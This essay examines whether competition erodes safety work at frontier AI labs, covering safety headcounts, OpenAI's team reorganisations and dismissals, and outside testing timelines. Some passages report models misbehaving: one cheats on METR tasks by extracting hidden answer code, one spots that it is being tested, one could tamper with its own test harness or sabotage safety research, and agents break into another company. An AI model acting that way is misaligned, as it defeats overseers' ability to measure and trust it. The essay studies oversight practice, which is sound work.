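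The complete offset is a feature of this simple contest, and it ends when developers have no more effort to move into speed. If the new capacity removed 80% of the danger, both would put everything into speed and the winner's system would fail only 20% of the time. In Gan's model, across the higher levels of productivity tested, labs offset only 26–34% of the safety gain. Either way, a lab may have better evaluators than it did two years ago without having less dangerous models, because management may have used the improvement to justify a faster schedule.

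Some kinds of safety capacity are easier to turn into speed than others. Better tests let a lab release sooner at the same risk, so a manager in a hurry will want them. A review board that can refuse a release is much less useful to that manager. If competition leads labs to build safety capacity at all, they should be more inclined to improve their tests than to set up such a board.

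## Safety staff at OpenAI and its rivals

The leading AI labs don't publish how many of their employees work on safety. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked four of them for figures and got none, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees. By that count, safety staff made up at most 3.4% of the total.

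Glass.ai's count could be too high or too low. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of the same column, Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who are usually outsiders paid to report faults. It probably also missed safety researchers whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but declined to give a better one. Even if Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the share would still be below 7%.

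A headcount doesn't measure how much authority safety staff have, and it leaves out engineers who spend only part of their week on safeguards. A small team with strong backing can also do a great deal. Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a Nobel Prize, came largely from a core team of about a dozen people. Glass.ai's count covers a single date, so it can't show whether the share of safety staff is falling, as the erosion hypothesis predicts.

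Glass.ai placed 119 of the 373 safety staff at Anthropic. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that the company had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. Safety staff would then make up about 4% of Anthropic and about 3% of the other three labs combined, a small gap for a company that presents itself as the careful one. Anthropic says safety is part of the work of all its key teams. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

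Job advertisements give some idea of where the labs are growing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the labs' open positions for Epoch AI in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research of all kinds, including safety, made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings, about 50 of them in research. One listing can lead to ten hires or none, so this is weak evidence of how many people the labs hire. But sales teams were probably growing faster than safety teams at both companies, which would lower the share of staff who work on safety.

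### Similar pressure, different labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies in six areas, including risk assessment, technical research and governance. Staff numbers affect the grades only indirectly. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Anthropic came first overall and led in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

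These companies compete in the same industry, so competition alone can't explain why one passes and another fails. Managers evidently have some choice. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

Competitive pressure shared by all the labs could still lower every grade by the same amount, and comparing the labs with one another would not reveal it. The index found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments even as their models became more powerful, which hints at such an effect.

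The pressure may not be equal either. The three labs with the best grades are also the three strongest competitors, and their grades are nearly the same. By Dafoe's definition, developers far behind have less reason to skimp on safety, yet the failing companies mostly trail the leaders. This pattern fits better with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which weak teams take risks, and with Rose's finding that small airlines had more accidents after bad years. Or the failing companies' owners may care less about safety. Six letter grades aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

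### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff more often and more publicly than its rivals have. In 2023 it created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian article based on CNBC's reporting, adds that the promise covered four years. The size of the promise depends on whether the 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 or to the amount it would have later. If the total tripled every year, as OpenAI's spending on computing has, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

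Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations in May 2024. OpenAI closed their team the same week and moved some of its members to other groups. The company said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

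This is the best evidence of erosion in OpenAI's early history. Safety researchers use computing power that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers, so a lab in a close race has a reason to ration it. The timing also fits, because OpenAI made its promise during GPT-4's long lead in Epoch AI's index and closed the team less than three months after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended that lead. But Leike blamed products, not competitors, and a company with no competitors can also prefer products to research.

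In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but failed after 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Sutskever reportedly played a key part in the attempt. Transformer reported that Leike and three other safety-minded employees who later left appear not to have signed the letter. The Superalignment team may have lost its influence because its leaders were on the losing side of this dispute, regardless of what Anthropic was doing.

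The losses were large for such a small field. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left. The team emptied quickly. Ten people were credited with the substance of a December 2023 post announcing grants for superalignment research, and only three of them were still at OpenAI five months later.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024, and the company spread his team across other departments. One reason he gave was limits on what he could publish, according to Obsolete. In discussing competition with China, Brundage also warned that a "zero-sum mentality" makes people more likely to cut corners on safety.

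The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models, lost its first two heads within about a year and a half. OpenAI moved the first, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team at the company. A spokesperson said that several teams shared the preparedness work by then.

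OpenAI also moved all its safety governance to a Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees whose leaders serve one-year terms. A spokesperson said the rotation would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". This could be an improvement, because a committee with a written remit can outlast any one manager. But much of the experience had already gone. In May 2024, the company had announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, with five senior technical staff among its original members. Within a year, only two were still in the same or similar jobs.

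One former employee told Obsolete that for a time Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Another said they could never tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. Both are anonymous and may have grievances. If the second is right, OpenAI lacked a record of who was responsible for what. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised the company to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

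None of the evidence links the changes at Preparedness to a competitor's actions, though Mądry's reassignment to work on reasoning may be a small exception. Later in 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and they became central to its competition with other labs. Moving the head of catastrophic-risk assessment to that work put an experienced researcher where the commercial return was higher. The Information also reported that the reassignment happened days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company, so there may have been other reasons for it.

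### Safety under a head of research

OpenAI disbanded another group, its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026, and in July it changed the reporting line for all its safety teams. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relays Wired's account of a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

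The memo went out before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face that month, so the merger was not a response to the disclosure. By Stan's count, the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated the report, then added a company spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

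The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams now handled these risks by subject, which nobody disputes. The disagreement is about whether people in several teams who report to one head of safety are still a Preparedness team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but OpenAI may have lost a group whose members looked at all the dangers together. That matters if, for instance, a model's skill at hacking makes its skill at improving itself more dangerous. Jain could still judge the combined risk, but she would have to draw on assessments from several teams.

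According to Constantin, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing. This is one of the few stated reasons connected to competition, since a company that lists its shares competes for investors' money, and investors like a simple organisation. The connection is indirect, because a company with no rivals might also simplify its organisation before selling shares.

### The case for integration and the case against

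The argument for putting safety staff inside research teams is fairly good. A separate team often gets a model when it is nearly finished, while safety researchers who work with the people training it can notice a problem early and change the training. Part of Heidecke's job was designing the rewards that shape a model's behaviour, which is hard to do from outside the research team. An executive in charge of both research and safety can also give the safety teams computing power without negotiating with another department.

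OpenAI's history supports this argument. The Superalignment team was separate, was led by a co-founder, and had been publicly promised resources, but it still ran short of computing power. Anthropic, which had the best grade in the safety index, describes its safety work as "not siloed into one function", so integration is not in itself a sign of neglect.

The argument against putting one executive in charge of both research and safety is that she can settle conflicts between them alone. Two executives who disagree about whether a model is ready have to take the dispute to someone above them, which leaves some record of it. A single executive may decide well, but colleagues who think she was wrong have no other executive to go to.

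This conflict arose within weeks of the merger. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and employees disagreed about how much METR should see. OpenAI said Glaese wanted to make sure that outside groups couldn't view the company's intellectual property, according to The Wall Street Journal's report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who worked for her, objected that METR would not get enough access. A head of safety with no other duties might have made the same decision, since OpenAI would want to protect its secrets in any case, but she would have had less reason to.

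Integrated staff are also harder to count. Outsiders can see when a company closes a team, but nobody outside notices when it gives a safety engineer in a product group a little more product work every month, and perhaps nobody inside does either. Rasmussen thought organisations drift towards accidents in this way. Competition could easily redirect safety work towards whatever customers notice through the same gradual changes.

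Integration suits the safety staff who build safeguards and make models behave well. The case for independence is much stronger for those who judge whether a model is safe to release, because a manager in a hurry would want to influence them. OpenAI's formal structure makes a similar distinction by having the Safety Advisory Group decide what precautions a model needs. But the group's members are employees, so their independence depends on who decides their pay and promotion.

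### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI and the researchers agree that the company had investigated how the three handled sensitive information, but they agree on little else.

On 1 September, The Information published an article claiming that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it stronger but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff suspected three of its researchers of leaking details of the company's model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Investigators asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

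Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement by OpenAI's research leaders. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details and said they generally keep employment matters private.

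The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any such leak. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He also said he had permission from OpenAI to discuss one proposal with Greenblatt and had removed its secrets first. In Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he says he believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests.

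Wang said OpenAI told her the reason in her case was her repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Either someone gave Wang the wrong reason or OpenAI had another one that it has not disclosed.

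Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the secrets it wants to protect. The researchers have an interest in describing themselves as whistleblowers, but they also made specific claims that the company could have answered and mostly didn't.

OpenAI had already dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on the Superalignment team, although Izmailov had since moved to work on reasoning. Five dismissals in under three years look like a pattern, but it is hard to be sure without knowing how many employees in other jobs OpenAI has dismissed for the same reason.

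Rivalry played a clearer part in this episode than in any of the reorganisations, whichever account is true. The designs at issue are among OpenAI's most valuable trade secrets. If the company is right, the researchers broke rules that exist largely to keep those secrets from competitors, and if the researchers are right, the company used those rules to get rid of people whose views were inconvenient. In both accounts, commercial secrecy made it risky for safety staff to talk to outside evaluators. Anthropic similarly excluded model architectures, because of the risk of leaks, when it gave METR's staff access close to that of its own employees.

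The dispute behind the dismissals was also about competition. Today's reasoning models write out their steps, which researchers read to catch misbehaviour. Some newer designs would reason for longer while writing down less, which might make them stronger and harder to monitor. In August, Balesni and colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. They wanted an agreement because a lab that gave up such designs alone could fall behind.

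OpenAI's research leaders accepted this in their reply to the researchers, writing that preserving the ability to monitor models "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had already warned about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The reply is unusually good evidence that competition threatens at least one safety tool, because OpenAI was defending itself against the charge of neglecting safety and had good reason to say instead that it could protect this safeguard on its own.

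The effect on the remaining staff is less certain. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or to talk to outsiders. OpenAI said critical debates about safety happen there every day. The three researchers also feared that the company would stop working with METR, but OpenAI later said it had run a pilot inside the company with researchers from METR and Redwood. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

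### Competition for researchers

Competition might also strengthen safety teams through the labour market. If good researchers prefer careful employers, a lab that neglects safety will lose them to its rivals. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that managers at the labs worry their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep people and to hire new ones.

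All seven of Anthropic's co-founders came from OpenAI, and one of them, Dario Amodei, said that OpenAI had become too commercial. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic called the competition for qualified employees exceptionally intense, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. A reputation for safety is valuable in that market, and Anthropic seems to use it to select staff as well as to attract them. Its interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

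The reward for safety is probably limited, though, because researchers also care about money, colleagues and interesting work. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, joined it too. A lab's staff as a whole also may not want what its safety researchers want. When OpenAI's employees had a chance to put pressure on their management in November 2023, nearly all of them, whatever their reasons, used it to bring Altman back.

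Anthropic has also struggled to keep staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company, by then worth $1 trillion on the stock market, and the safety movement that helped create it.

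Growth and wealth make this harder to avoid. If Palazzolo's figures are right, at least 90% of Anthropic's employees in May 2026 had joined within the previous two and a half years. Base salaries for its senior software engineers range from $350,000 to $850,000, and its shares could make hundreds of employees millionaires. Amodei has reportedly worried that such sums will make it harder to keep people who care about the company's mission. One anonymous candidate wrote online that they would not be happy if the shares fell to zero.

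Even when researchers choose the more careful lab, the industry doesn't necessarily become safer. If ten safety researchers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, the two companies still employ the same number between them. But OpenAI has fewer people who might object to a hasty release, so it becomes less careful while Anthropic becomes more careful. That is an improvement only if the loss persuades OpenAI to change. Anthropic's founders also added another frontier developer to the race when they left OpenAI. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding a developer makes every lab less careful.

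The labs also recruit from the outside organisations that might check them. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists economists and philosophers who left universities in 2026 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI. The median American professor in philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, depending on the subject, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Recruits can also see what the labs are building, which may attract them more than the money.

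A lab that hires a knowledgeable critic gains safety capacity, so any count of its staff would seem to support the building hypothesis. But the public loses someone who could have criticised the lab freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up his equity in the company to keep that freedom. Doing the same would cost much more at the labs' current valuations.

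## Time and resources for testing before release

A lab can weaken its safety work without losing any safety staff by giving them less time with each new model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains that before a release, a developer normally tests a model, fixes the problems it finds and tests again. Outside testers often take part because they have specialist knowledge and different ideas about what might go wrong.

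### What a test needs

Testers need a version of the model close to the one customers will use. Labs save snapshots of a model during training, and an early snapshot may lack an ability the finished model has. Testers also want a version without safeguards, since a refusal can hide what the model is able to do.

Tests use computing power too, and a test that uses little of it can make a model look weaker than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned about this in July 2026 and added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

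Test sets stop being useful once models score full marks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved nearly every exercise in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. In the model's system card, the document a lab publishes about a model and its tests, Anthropic admitted that its existing hacking tests could no longer track progress (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers more than 200 pages of such results). Good testers are scarce as well. METR's head, Beth Barnes, said in September 2026 that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

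A single release date mostly cuts the time for testing and does little harm to test sets or teams, which take months or years to build. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, testers have less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that in one to three weeks testers can try known methods and find obvious faults, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

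A longer test can delay the release, and the developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, so that the testers assess a different version from the one it releases. With a fixed launch date, a lab has to choose between a long test of an early snapshot and a short test of the final version.

When a lab shortens its testing schedule, the time to act on results is probably the easiest part to cut, because a test that ends the day before launch still produces a result to publish. If one round of testing and fixing takes four working days, a lab with twenty working days can complete five rounds. With only five days, it can complete one round and has too little time left to check properly whether the fix worked.

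### The Financial Times report on OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). OpenAI was then about to release its reasoning model o3.

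Some researchers inside the company also thought that it no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. That would fit the redirection hypothesis, since customers wouldn't notice if such tests got worse, but the claim comes from unnamed people and no figures support it.

OpenAI replied that it relied on automated tools and tested versions close to the final model. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well, while testers worried that they had seen less advanced versions than the public would get. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety policy. OpenAI did not dispute the number of days in any of these replies.

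The comparison with GPT-4 is less fair than it looks, because the six months may describe a whole testing programme, while "less than a week" describes what some testers got. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts seven months before GPT-4's release but didn't disclose how long each of them had access. The recruiting date comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen of the testing periods that labs and testers have disclosed. An AI model did the research for the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so it may contain errors. Anthropic's system card supports the entry for Opus 4.6, and Charnock and colleagues support the one for Sonnet 4.5.

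| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
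| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these tests lasted 20 business days, but the list doesn't show a steady decline. METR had only six days with o1-preview, seven months before the Financial Times report, and its time with OpenAI's models rose from a week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5. Competition was close throughout that period, so either something other than rivalry determined the length of the tests or OpenAI reacted to the criticism. The list leaves out every test whose length nobody disclosed.

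City AM blames the cuts on OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. The pace of releases makes that plausible. The median leading model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, and twenty business days, or four weeks, is more than half that time. At that pace, three or four new leaders would appear during a six-month test. However, when a lab releases models more often, it changes less each time, and smaller changes need less testing.

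### Outside testers in 2026

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Many of them had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

A cap on daily runs makes a short test much less likely to catch rare dangerous behavior. Suppose testers can make 100 runs a day and the model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs on average. They have a 39% chance of seeing it in five days and an 86% chance in 20 days. Without the cap, they could make all 2,000 runs in an afternoon if they could pay for them. A lab can improve a test considerably by raising the cap, without moving its launch date. A deadline doesn't easily explain the cap, although customers and testers may be competing for the same computing power.

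Harder tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it. Twenty flaws would cost $1–2 million before anyone ran the test. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

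Easier tests soon stop being useful. David Slater of the security company Armadin said the company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026).

AISI reported spending three working days testing whether an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, although it was better at telling tests from real use when asked. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final version. Because AISI had already built the tests, three days were apparently enough to learn something useful, but it warned that a model might commit sabotage extremely rarely or wait until it was confident of not being caught.

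Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. The model so often said it might be in a test that Apollo thought its usual methods would reveal little about how it behaved elsewhere. New experiments would have taken a significant amount of time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without one and published Apollo's explanation. This is the clearest recent example of a short schedule limiting outside testing, although neither organisation wrote that Apollo had asked for a delay. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that outside testers now need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

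Better access doesn't guarantee a clear result. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without guardrails, and the model's full written reasoning. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as failures gave a time horizon of 11 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. More days of testing with the same tasks would hardly have helped, but time to write tasks that are harder to cheat on might have.

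METR did not state how long it had the model. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report, and the company could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions as a result. Still, labs give outside testers access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". This gives testers a reason to hold back public complaints, so their reports may understate the problem.

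Testers' access also varies between labs. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models they tested, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Governments also influence who can test a model before release. In September 2026 Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Later that month, AISI reportedly did not get early access to the new OpenAI and Anthropic models because the White House wanted American authorities to test them first (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If the reports are right, AISI lost early access because of American policy, not because the labs were in a hurry. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that testing after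 launch can still find faults, but too late to change the safeguards that customers first meet.

American policy could also give testers more time. A 2026 order asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to R&D World. The figure had been 90 days. Compliance is voluntary, and the wording "up to" sets no minimum.

### Late and missing system cards

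Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a system card. It published a short card about three weeks later, and in June it published a fuller technical report with the results of its dangerous-capability tests. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card, and published one in August.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor then working on safety at OpenAI, condemned xAI's release because it came with no system card and no thorough published safety evaluation (The Vanguard USA). Barak worked for a competitor, which is a reason to discount his criticism a little. But his criticism also shows how rivalry might support safety work, since a competitor's researchers know what a proper card contains and have an incentive to point out that one is missing. xAI published its card within weeks, but nothing shows that Barak's remarks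 were the cause.

A lab that publishes its card late may still have run its tests. Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI shortly before the dispute, wrote that many people there worked on safety and that most of their work went unpublished. By his account, a small team had built Codex, the company's coding agent, in seven weeks. A company working at that speed could easily finish its tests and write them up later. But until the card appears, customers and outside researchers have to trust that the lab did the testing, and most of them decide whether to use the model during those weeks.

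### Can automation replace the lost days?

OpenAI's 2025 reply has become stronger as its tools have improved. The company wrote that GPT-5.6 went through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", with human attackers and large-scale automated tests. It did not specify whether "most extensive" meant more days, more people or more runs. If software can do in a night what a team once did in a month, the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was.

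Anthropic reports that an AI auditor carried out about 2,400 investigations of Opus 4.6, each a conversation or task designed to bring out bad behaviour. At an hour each, they would have taken one person 60 working weeks. In another test, twenty auditors worked in parallel, pooled their results and chose new questions, repeating this cycle about fifty times. Among other things, they found that the model reliably refused plain requests for help making controlled drugs but occasionally helped when the request used molecular formulas.

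Labs can also start testing before training ends. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 and used the highest score among them to judge dangerous abilities. This partly answers the worry that an early snapshot is too weak. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a similar assessment in which Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release snapshots. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that outside testing belongs in the training period, because a badly behaved model can do harm inside the lab long before any customer sees it. If he is right, the number of days just before release is the wrong measure of testing time.

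Automation speeds up only part of the work, however. Suppose a 20-day evaluation consists of 14 days of running tests and six days in which people read the results, design new questions and fix faults. Running the tests ten times faster shortens the evaluation to 7.4 days. If the lab then allows only three days, it can still run all the tests, but people have just 1.6 days for work that takes six.

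Thousands of test runs can also miss problems nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's main set of automated tests did not give models a simulated computer with a screen. When its auditor did so in a small pilot, Opus 4.6 wrote instructions in a spreadsheet for making mustard gas. This sort of misuse was absent or much rarer in text-only tests. Opus 4.5, which had been on sale since November, behaved similarly in the same pilot.

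OpenAI had a similar experience with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The company's existing tests missed unwanted behaviour that staff noticed during limited, monitored use. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. It concluded that labs need to combine pre-release tests with a limited first deployment that they can stop. This is a good reason to release models gradually, but OpenAI is also acknowledging that some faults take time to appear, however fast the tests run.

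Automating tests carries its own risk when time is short. Anthropic reported that it used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to repair the software that was testing that same model. A model with hidden aims could in principle tamper with its own tests. Anthropic didn't think this had happened, but warned that on a tight schedule "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". This disclosure deserves more weight than a lab's praise of its own thoroughness, because the company had no obvious reason to volunteer it.

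OpenAI's reply is therefore about half right. Calendar time is a poor measure of how many known dangers a lab has tested for, but a much better measure of whether anyone could investigate an unexpected result. Unexpected results matter most when a model is much more capable than the one before it.

Labs already hold most of the data needed to determine how much testing has suffered. For each model, they could publish when each testing team received each snapshot, how that snapshot differed from the released model, how many staff hours and how much computing power the team used, and which findings changed or delayed the product. Researchers could then compare the testing dates with rivals' launches, accounting for how much each model had improved on the previous one. If tests got shorter just before competitors' releases and the number of serious faults found afterwards rose, there would be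 a strong case that testing had eroded.

An experiment would be better still. A lab could give a model whose faults it already knows to two equally skilled teams that don't know them. Both teams would have the same tools, but one would have five days and the other 20. If the second team found little more than the first, critics would have to drop the complaint that tests are too short. The embedded assessors who began work at OpenAI in November 2026 offer a rougher comparison, since Apollo's team of six has four months there, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

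## Published safety policies and clauses about rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy. Such policies set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards each capability level requires. A manager in a hurry will find it harder to shorten a test that the company has publicly promised than one that nobody outside the lab expects, so a policy could protect some of the time and authority that competition threatens.

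Anthropic borrowed the design from biology laboratories, which follow stricter rules when they handle more dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). If tests showed that a new model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need ASL-3 safeguards, such as stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft, and would pause if they weren't ready. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

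Anthropic also wanted other labs to copy the policy. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a competitor that takes safety seriously makes the others follow because their customers, staff and regulators will ask why they don't do the same. If every lab had to solve certain safety problems before it could release a stronger model, competition would push labs to invest in solving them. This would raise *b*, the amount by which safety effort helps a developer win in the hypothetical contest between speed and safety.

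The argument is Anthropic's main answer to critics who think the company made the race worse by joining it. It holds only if rivals adopt similar policies because Anthropic did, and if those policies change how the rivals behave.

### Who followed, and when

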